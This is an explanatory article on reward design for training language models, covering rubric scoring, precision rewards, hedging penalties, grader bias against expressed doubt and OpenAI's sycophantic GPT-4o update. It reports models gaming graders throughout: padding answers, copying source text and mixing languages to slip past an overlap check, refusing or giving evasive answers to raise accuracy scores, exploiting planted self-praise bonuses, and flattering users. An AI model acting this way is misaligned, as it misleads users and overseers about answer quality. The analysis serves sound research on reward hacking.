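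The ProRubric researchers' own method scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. It also caps the whole reward at a score for how well evidence supports all of the answer's claims, so an answer that meets 90% of its rubric but scores 0.5 for support gets at most 0.5. The cap targets fabrication more directly than grouping does. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than with GRPO and a fixed grader, but the method also changes several other things, so the cap may account for only part of the gain.

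### Making one criterion depend on another

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a problem related to compensation. Some criteria should count only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence well makes little sense if the evidence is wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A weighted sum ignores these links, and the researchers call the resulting undeserved credits and penalties false credit propagation.

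Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of the links in each rubric before training. If a criterion has one prerequisite, its score becomes:

adjusted score = own score × (prerequisite's score + (1 − prerequisite's score) × share kept)

The share kept is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. In the clinical-trials rubric, a designer could add an unweighted criterion, "Every trial named is real", and make it a strong prerequisite for "Names three trials". The padded list would then earn 0.8 points instead of 4 for naming three trials. Its reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.48, below the candid answer's 0.6, without any change to the weights.

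Across tests in medicine, writing and law, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 after training with GEAR and 66.4 with a plain weighted sum. A stricter version, which removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, scored 64.0. It probably scored lower because graders make mistakes, and a strict rule turns one wrong "no" into several lost credits. In 300 linked pairs of criteria that human annotators checked, the strict version kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved, and GEAR kept 65%.

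For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion. The model improved overall, but the paper doesn't report a separate test of this rule.

Lv and colleagues measured success mainly by rubric scores. Rubric scores also rose in the ProRubric experiments, even though appropriateness fell by half. Lv and colleagues also asked people to compare answers, and GEAR's won 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But these judges rated how well the answers fit the rubric, and no medical or legal experts checked the facts.

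## Rewarding precision in long answers

Checklist rewards measure how much of the wanted content an answer covers and mostly leave the rest of the answer unscored. The natural counterpart is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. But a model trained for precision alone can learn to write shorter, vaguer or less relevant answers, so researchers have combined precision with measures of coverage and relevance. These combinations have worked better than adding accuracy criteria to a checklist, but they can still penalize a model for expressing honest doubt.

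### What the share of true claims rewards

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision when the claim's probability of being true is higher than the share of the answer's existing claims that are true. Suppose eight of an answer's ten claims are true. Adding a specific claim with a 70% chance of being true will lower precision on average, so the model scores better by leaving it out, however useful it would be. Adding a commonplace that is almost certainly true will raise precision on average, even if it has little to do with the question. A sentence too vague to contain a checkable claim doesn't affect precision.

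Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an example from their early experiments at Meta. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. They point out that, in the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same Wikipedia article and score very well on both precision and detail.

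### Meta's three-part reward

The Meta team checked answers with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and looks for support for each one in web search results. The original version took about two minutes per answer, so they rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. If T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number with support, the reward is:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, 0 if not)

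The first term is precision, with 1 added to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra true claim worth less than the one before. For the third, the original model writes its own answer to the question and judges whether the new answer is better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first by imitation and then with a form of GRPO, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

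| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
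| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed here. Only about half of the original model's claims were true, so adding a claim that was more likely true than false tended to raise the score. The 1 added to the denominator also penalizes very short answers, since one true claim scores 0.5 and thirty true claims score 0.97. But the answers did become less relevant, and adding the detail term made this worse. Precision and the number of true claims both rose, while the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model was adding general statements that had less to do with the question. A developer who tracked only precision and detail would have picked this version as the best.

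Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with a reward for precision alone. The team chose this version as its main model, so the headline result, 23 points more precision and 23% more true claims than the original model, comes from a reward with no detail term.

Preventing answers from getting shorter was not enough to keep them helpful. The team also trained a model directly on pairs of answers that differed in length by at most 10%, where the preferred answer was the more precise one. Its precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but its win rate was 37.8%.

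No one checked these results by hand, partly because checking a long answer that way costs an estimated $4. One published pair of answers suggests that even the main model replaces some risky facts with vague statements. Asked about New York's Bellevue Hospital, the original model invented a founder and an annual number of emergency visits, and falsely said that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left all of this out, but it wrote that the hospital had undergone significant transformations over the years, which is true of almost any old hospital.

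### When every claim has to be true

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. It gave an answer 1 point if a reference text supported every claim and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content and another 0.2 for formatting faults. They report that models commonly learned an "evasive strategy" of brief or uninformative answers. The next table, calculated from their published averages, shows how this reward changed Qwen3-4B's answers.

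| Test | True claims, before → after | Unsupported claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FactScore) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| General topics (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text (FACTS Grounding) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

The biographies clearly improved. On the other two tests, where the model was already fairly accurate, its answers lost about three true claims for every unsupported one removed. The share of biographies rated fully correct rose from 5% to 44%, but the model also learned to refuse about 30% of those requests, and the team counted an answer with no claims as correct, so refusals may account for most of the 44%.

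The penalty for thin content was probably too small to keep the model from favoring bare answers. A bare answer that is certainly true scores 0.8. Expanding it scores 1 if all the new material is true and 0 if any of it is false, so expanding raises the expected score only when the model is more than 80% sure that the whole addition is true. If the addition contains ten independent claims, the model has to be about 98% sure of each one.

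The team tried two other incentives for detail. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's answer made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate answers, although it was supposed to ignore accuracy.

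*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also used an all-or-nothing reward, but its model kept nearly the same number of correct claims. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with this reward, and to 51.7% with a graded VeriScore reward. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with the graded one.

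Two differences might explain why this model stayed informative. Its grader failed an answer only if a retrieved document contradicted it, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues' grader also failed claims that the reference text didn't mention, so any extra detail risked a failing grade. Chen, Asai and colleagues also penalized drift from the starting model, a penalty that Wang, Yang and colleagues had removed, and stopped training if a general test score fell by more than 10%. Neither team tested which difference mattered. The drawback of looking only for contradictions is that an invented detail passes if no retrieved document covers it.

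Demanding complete accuracy can leave a model with very little to say. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) compares ways of meeting a requested level of factual accuracy. When the level was 100%, a method that removed low-confidence facts from finished answers deleted everything. A model trained to meet the requested level still gave some information, but only 23.6% of its outputs consisted entirely of verified facts.

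### FORK: counting the sentences an answer needs

Counting true claims treats a trivial fact like an important one. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore proposes also measuring how many of the relevant facts an answer includes, with more weight on important ones. A rubric already lists what an answer should contain and how much each item matters. Ryu and colleagues combine rubric coverage with precision in a reward called FORK, which works as follows:

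- A language model splits the answer into sentences and discards greetings, headings and the like.
- For each criterion the answer meets, the grader finds the sentences that contribute to it. The criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each.
- A sentence counts as needed if its total credit, over all criteria, reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer.
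- The grader separately marks a sentence as correct only if it contains no factual error.

Precision here is the number of sentences that are both needed and correct, divided by the number of all sentences. The reward is then:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, and a higher β gives coverage more weight. The next table applies the formula to the request for three clinical trials, using the earlier rubric's positive criteria and a threshold of half a credit. The padded list has one sentence about the user's claim and one for each trial, and two of the trials are invented.

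| Answer | Coverage | Needed and correct sentences | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded list | 1.0 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Padded list with eight sentences of general background | 1.0 | 2 of 12 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Candid answer | 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |

The background material would not lower the reward under a weighted sum, but here it more than halves it. The candid answer still scores slightly lower than the padded list because its third sentence, which says the model can't name any other trials, meets no criterion and so counts as unneeded. If the rubric had a criterion with weight 2 for saying when an answer falls short of the request, the candid answer would score 0.80 and the padded list 0.63. FORK therefore rewards this kind of honesty only if the rubric includes a criterion for it.

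Ryu and colleagues used FORK and several alternatives to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts from RubricHub. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers and, without seeing the rubric, compared them with the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Win rate over original model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
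| Standard weighted coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| One overall preference judgment | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be needed and every claim to be correct, which is what FORK measures. They barely helped, probably because an answer can fail each of them only once, whereas under FORK every bad sentence lowers the reward. ProRubric reports a larger benefit from one general criterion, though it used a different model and measure of quality.

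One of the published answers is an extreme case of padding. The model trained on weighted coverage was asked whether allergies cause coughing. It answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and then answered again at greater length. It did this several times until the text was cut off.

Training on a single overall preference score nearly matched FORK's win rate. For that score, the grader compares each answer with the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness, and gives 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. But FORK's answers scored about 6 points higher on precision and about 5 points higher on coverage.

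The harmonic mean also did better than a plain average of precision and coverage, which gave 55.3% precision but only 26.2% coverage. An average rewards a point of either equally, while the harmonic mean, at the levels FORK reached, rewards a point of coverage about 2.7 times as much as a point of precision, so training favors improving the weaker score. Setting β to 1.25 raised coverage to 35.8%, the same as with the standard reward, with precision at 49.0%. Answers were still less than half as long as under the standard reward.

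FORK did not make the model more accurate than it was before training. On a 7-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of answers at 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after training with the standard reward and 4.81 after training with FORK. FORK's main improvement over the original model was in completeness, which rose from 4.83 to 5.73.

The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A variant of FORK whose precision criteria were written before training won 20.7% of comparisons under one set of instructions and 88.6% under another, while FORK won most comparisons under both. FORK also did well outside its training data. On HealthBench, it won 74.1% of comparisons, compared with 7.1% for the standard reward, with almost the same coverage. On ResearchQA, a science version of FORK won 67.1%, compared with 16.1%, but its coverage was 5.5 points lower.

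### Copying and hedging

Models can also raise a claim-checking score without becoming more truthful. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, rewarded a model at Ant Group using a detector that checks whether a summary follows from its source text. The model began copying text from the prompt. When the team penalized copying, it mixed Chinese and English, which got around the overlap check. When they penalized mixing languages, it used repetitive sentence structures, so they added a fourth term to discourage those. The finished 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on this measure, down from 2.8%.

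Hedging is harder to catch because some of it is honest. It pays whenever the grader is lenient enough toward hedged claims that turn out to be wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with the problem in long image captions. In this method, a judge model lists the differences between a caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image and counts the errors by severity. The researchers told the judge to treat hedges such as "possibly" or "A or B" as errors where the image is clear, and to accept them where it isn't. They also multiply the reward by a penalty:

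multiplier = e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A caption can contain one hedge per 90 words without penalty, so a 250-word caption can contain two. A third hedge multiplies its reward by 0.905, and a total of seven multiplies it by 0.607.

Without the penalty, the trained model used 1.75 hedging expressions per 100 words, even though the judge already marked down unjustified ones. With the penalty, it used 0.89. In a 250-word caption, that is a drop from about four hedges to about two, which is close to the free allowance. Accuracy hardly changed. On 160 test images, hallucinations fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The comparison doesn't include the hedging rate before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the hedging came from training.

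A captioning model can also avoid errors by leaving things out. When the researchers replaced the list of differences with a single score from 0 to 10, captions quickly became shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts, even though the judge's instructions asked for good coverage. Weighting severe errors more heavily had a similar effect within ClaimDiff-RL. Before the researchers added the hedge penalty, moving from equal weights to the strongest setting cut hallucinations from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption but raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92.

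The hedge penalty may also suppress justified doubt. It counts matches to a list of words and phrases that includes "about", "approximately" and "appears", so a caption that puts a crowd at "about forty people" uses part of its allowance. The count does not depend on the image, so a hedge about a blurred sign counts as much as one about a plainly red car.

The formula can reward guessing more than admitting doubt. Suppose the judge finds ten differences and the caption is otherwise as good as the reference, for a reward of 0.5. If the image leaves a detail unclear, one hedge beyond the allowance lowers the reward to 0.452. Omitting the detail lowers it to 0.461 if the judge counts that as a medium error. A guess stated without a hedge gets 0.5 if it is right and 0.45 if it is badly wrong. On average, guessing therefore scores higher than hedging when the guess has more than a 5% chance of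 being right, and higher than omission when that chance is above about 22%. Hedging is never the best choice here, since omission scores higher. Penalizing only the hedges that the judge found unjustified would avoid this problem.

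## Kimi K2's rubric and graders that mark down doubt

A model can raise its reward by hedging if the grader judges hedged claims leniently. Graders can also make the opposite mistake by marking down an answer for expressing doubt, even when its facts are right. The Chinese company Moonshot AI warned of this risk in the rubric it used to train Kimi K2, an open model it released in July 2025.

### How Kimi K2 graded its own answers

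Moonshot had Kimi K2 grade its own answers on tasks that software can't check the way it checks math or code, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The model wrote several answers to a prompt and then, acting as a critic, ranked them by comparing pairs. The critic used core rubrics for general quality, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction.

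The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and objectivity. The clarity rubric favors succinct answers and calls for "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice. None of them measures whether the answer is true. Even the rubric on "objective and grounded" interaction is about avoiding flattery and remarks on the user's question. For accuracy, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find claims that a supplied text didn't support, and it kept updating the critic with results from tasks that software could check.

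Moonshot lists two prescriptive rules. Answers "must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question", and they must not contain self-justification, which the rule defines as "any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good". Both rules target easy ways to impress a grader.

Moonshot then warns that the rubric may favor answers that "appear confident and assertive", even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It attributes this to the preference for a single clear answer and to the prescriptive rules, which prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". But neither of the two listed rules mentions hedging. Either the list is incomplete, or Moonshot treats a hedge as a comment on the answer's own quality, like self-praise, even though a hedge can help a user decide how far to trust the answer.

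Moonshot calls overconfidence a potential side effect but gives no figure for it. The rubric also has no weights that a developer could adjust to fix the problem. Some criteria can be mandatory, but the critic balances the rest by its own judgment, much as InstructGPT's contractors did. In the example of the three clinical trials, the critic could mark down the candid answer both for naming only one trial and for saying that the model knows of no others.

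### Right answers that sound unsure

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether tone affects graders even when they have the correct answer. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and used GPT-4o to add phrases of confidence or doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the facts. Five language models then marked each version right or wrong against a reference answer. The table shows how often they accepted answers written by GPT-4.

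| Grader | Right, plain | Right, with doubt | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five graders accepted fewer right answers when the answers expressed doubt. The exception, GPT-4-turbo, is older than GPT-4o, so newer graders aren't necessarily fairer. The added doubt hardly affected human judges. On a sample of 100 answers, they were correct 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for those that expressed doubt.

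Some of the graders' strictness may be defensible, since one of the added phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could take for a refusal. But the effect was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as judge and no reference answer, a stronger model beat a weaker one 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added doubt to the stronger model's answers.

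Reward models have a similar bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a standard test set that pairs better answers with worse ones, and added a confidence score to the end of each answer. They then gave reward models, including ArmoRM, two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models usually preferred the confident copy, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

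Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why models state higher confidence after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also write that ordinary training of this kind made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. But for their Llama model, the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each confidence level shrank in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, which narrows the gap for an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same.

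More recent reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a successor to the test on which ArmoRM did well. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer carried that phrase and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

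Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against doubt without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on plain and doubtful versions of the same answers, found the direction that separated them, and removed it. The corrected reward models scored plain wording higher on questions where they already distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and doubtful wording higher where they didn't.

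### Why a larger accuracy weight makes it worse

Suppose a wrong answer earns no accuracy credit, a plain right answer earns full credit, and a hedged right answer earns a share v of it. If the model has a chance p of being right and accuracy has a weight of a, hedging lowers the expected reward by:

loss from hedging = a × p × (1 − v)

Whenever v is below 1, the model scores higher by sounding certain, no matter how unsure it is. A designer who raises the weight on accuracy to make a model more honest increases the penalty for admitting doubt.

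GPT-4o's grades in the table would discourage hedging at every level of confidence. Hedging lowered the acceptance rate by 19 percentage points for right answers and 6.5 points for wrong ones, so the average loss is a × (0.065 + 0.125p), where a is the accuracy weight and p is the model's confidence in its answer. The loss is about 10% of the accuracy weight for a model that is 30% sure and 18% for one that is 90% sure.

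Reducing the weight on accuracy may not help under GRPO, because when a group contains only two reward values, GRPO cancels out the size of the gap between them. If all eight answers in a group are right but the grader rejects the two that express doubt, each of those two gets an advantage of −1.73, whether accuracy has a weight of 10 or 0.1.

A bonus for hedging could offset the loss, but its effect depends on the grader. With GPT-4o, a bonus worth 12.75% of the accuracy weight would make hedging raise the expected score only when the model is less than 50% sure, which is roughly what a designer would want. With Llama-3-70B, hedging loses more points on wrong answers (8.3) than on right ones (3.0), so a bonus between those two values would encourage the model to hedge the answers it is most sure of. These rates are rough, since GPT-4 gave only 156 wrong answers, but they show how hard it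 would be to correct a grader's bias by adjusting weights.

### Whether training exploits the bias

A grader's bias affects what a model learns only if the model's answers trigger it during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a system for observing this. One grader scores each answer against a rubric. A second adds 0.5 to the reward if it detects a feature the researchers chose to reward: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The researchers can then compare the rubric score with the total reward, which the policy is trained to increase.

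They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical prompts, planting one bias in each of eight runs. In six runs the model learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. This began as early as step 68 for blessings in medical answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. In the other two, it didn't exploit the bias, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

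Rewarding self-praise did the most harm in medicine. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. This supports Moonshot's decision to ban self-justification, even if its rules on hedging have side effects.

None of CHERRL's runs tested a bias against doubt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing one in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, one of the five that preferred wrong answers stated plainly to ones that expressed doubt. After 600 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model's expressed confidence was no higher than at the start, so a biased grader does not always produce an overconfident model.

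Confidence did rise when the team subtracted points for length. Answers became shorter, but the model also became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The same reward model without the length penalty didn't raise confidence or lower TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes. One possible reason is that a model can shorten its answers by dropping hedges. Moonshot also rewarded succinct answers and penalized those that exceeded a length limit, so Kimi K2's training may have created similar pressure.

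### Wrong answers without a hedge

Finished models often answer wrongly without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a clear version and one with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% to 82.5% across the models.

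That figure slightly overstates how certain the models sounded. The raters counted phrases such as "I think" or "might" as hedges, but they put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the unhedged answers expressed a little doubt.

When the missing detail made a question unclear, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear versions. The models stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 5.7% of their answers to unclear questions. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to unclear questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

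Sadi and colleagues measured behavior but did not test what caused it. They had no versions of the models from before and after reinforcement learning, and no models trained with different graders. Their instructions also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Prompt wording can affect hedging, as Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, where praising caution in the prompt made gpt-oss-20b hedge more and give fewer confident wrong answers.

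A model might quickly learn to avoid hedging if its grader marks hedging down. In CHERRL, the model exploited a planted feature sooner if that feature was relatively common in its early good answers. The team measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. The ratio ranged from 0.53 to 1.09 for the six biases that the model exploited. For unhedged wording in the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, it works out at about 2.6, because the models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones. However, the CHERRL pattern may not carry over to hedging. It comes from six runs with one small model, and Lamparth and colleagues' run without a length penalty is a counterexample.

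### Useful and empty hedges

Moonshot says its rubric often treats hedges as uninformative or performative, and some hedges are. When InstructGPT refused to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin, the user learned nothing. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, marking the phrase down does no harm, because it doesn't show which answers are doubtful.

A grader can identify an empty hedge by deleting the words of doubt and seeing whether a checkable claim remains. "It may have been 1987" becomes "It was 1987," which the grader can check. "Results could vary and more research might help" leaves no such claim, so the grader can fairly treat it as unresponsive.

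When an answer still makes a claim without its hedges, that answer alone can't show whether the doubt was justified, because a well-founded "probably" will sometimes accompany a right answer. A developer can remove the hedges from many answers, check the claims against an answer key, and compare error rates for claims that had hedges and those that didn't. If the rates are the same, the hedges carry no information about accuracy.

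The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study narrowly pass this test. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would express more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The result was 0.56. A perfect score is 1, and a model that hedged every answer or none would score 0.5.

The test has to use the words that users see. DeVilling (2025) points out in the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* that a model's internal probabilities can match its accuracy perfectly while every answer sounds certain. Users could not tell which of those answers were more likely to be right.

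A grader can discourage empty hedges without punishing useful ones. Fein and colleagues propose that a plain right answer should score highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. If these score 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 points, hedging raises the expected score only when the model is less than 60% sure, so a model that hedges everything loses points on the answers it knows well. A rule that bans phrases such as "I might be wrong" penalizes them whether or not the model has reason to doubt its answer.

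## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and rewards for user approval

Users who rate a chatbot can favor answers that agree with them, much as Moonshot's critic could favor answers that sound confident. A model trained on their ratings may become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

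### An extra reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. Staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

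Neither post gives the weights or describes the primary signal. But if the signals were added together, a new one could weaken the primary signal's influence even if the primary signal's weight stayed the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.25 points higher than an agreeable answer, and each of three changes gives the agreeable answer an extra 0.1. The correction still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the agreeable answer scores 0.05 higher. Testing each change separately would not reveal this. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

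OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Calacci (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of conversations from 38 users. Models tended to become more agreeable when they had information about the user, and memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

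### Good scores and a bad feeling

According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good before launch, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up had an advantage. None of these tests measured sycophancy specifically.

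Some expert testers who had tried the model by hand reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores and positive reactions from users and decided to launch the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

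OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- Training would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

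### When agreeing with a mistaken user pays

Suppose a user is wrong about something, and the model can either correct the mistake or agree with it. Let a be the weight on accuracy and b the weight on approval. A correction earns all the accuracy points, a. Agreement earns them too unless the grader notices the error, which happens with probability q, so its average is a(1 − q). Agreement also earns extra approval, d, which adds bd to the reward. Agreeing therefore has the higher expected reward when:

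bd > aq

For example, a user believes that a clinical trial proved a drug prevents strokes, when the trial found no effect. The rubric gives accuracy a weight of 3 and approval a weight of 1. Agreeing with the user raises the approval score by 0.6, and the grader notices the error 15% of the time. By agreeing, the model gains 0.6 points for approval and loses an average of 0.45 points for accuracy.

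A better fact-checker that detected the error 30% of the time would raise the loss to 0.9. Halving the approval weight instead would cut the gain to 0.3. Either change would halve the ratio of gain to loss, from 1.33 to 0.67, so the correction would earn the higher expected reward.

Thumbs-up ratings are a poor source of accuracy marks in this situation because the user giving the rating holds the false belief. If those ratings are the only reward, q is close to zero, and agreeing earns more reward whenever users like it even slightly more than being corrected. Another signal has to penalize wrong answers, as OpenAI's primary signal apparently did until the update.

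### Agreement that gets past the grader

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generalize this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that when training pushes only weakly toward higher rewards, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When training pushes harder, the highest-scoring agreeing answers matter more than the average.

This makes the grader's mistakes more important. Suppose the grader detects the error about the stroke drug in some wordings of the answer but not others. At a detection rate of 15%, 85% of agreeing answers get past the grader, and each scores 0.6 points more than a correction. Training can then favor the wordings that go undetected. The next table applies the paper's formula for the mathematically optimal policy to this example. The last three columns show how much training multiplies the odds of agreeing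 rather than correcting, for three strengths of the penalty on drifting from the starting model.

| Setting | Average gain from agreeing | Drift penalty 10 | Drift penalty 1 | Drift penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +0.15 | × 1.02 | × 1.56 | × 343 |
| Grader notices 30% of errors | −0.30 | × 0.98 | × 1.30 | × 282 |
| Half the approval weight | −0.15 | × 0.99 | × 1.16 | × 17 |
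| Both changes | −0.60 | × 0.95 | × 0.97 | × 14 |

Either lowering the approval weight or improving the grader is enough to make agreement less common if the drift penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, agreement becomes far more common even after both changes, although agreeing lowers the score on average. In that case, lowering the approval weight helps much more than improving the grader, because a grader that catches twice as many errors still misses 70% of them.

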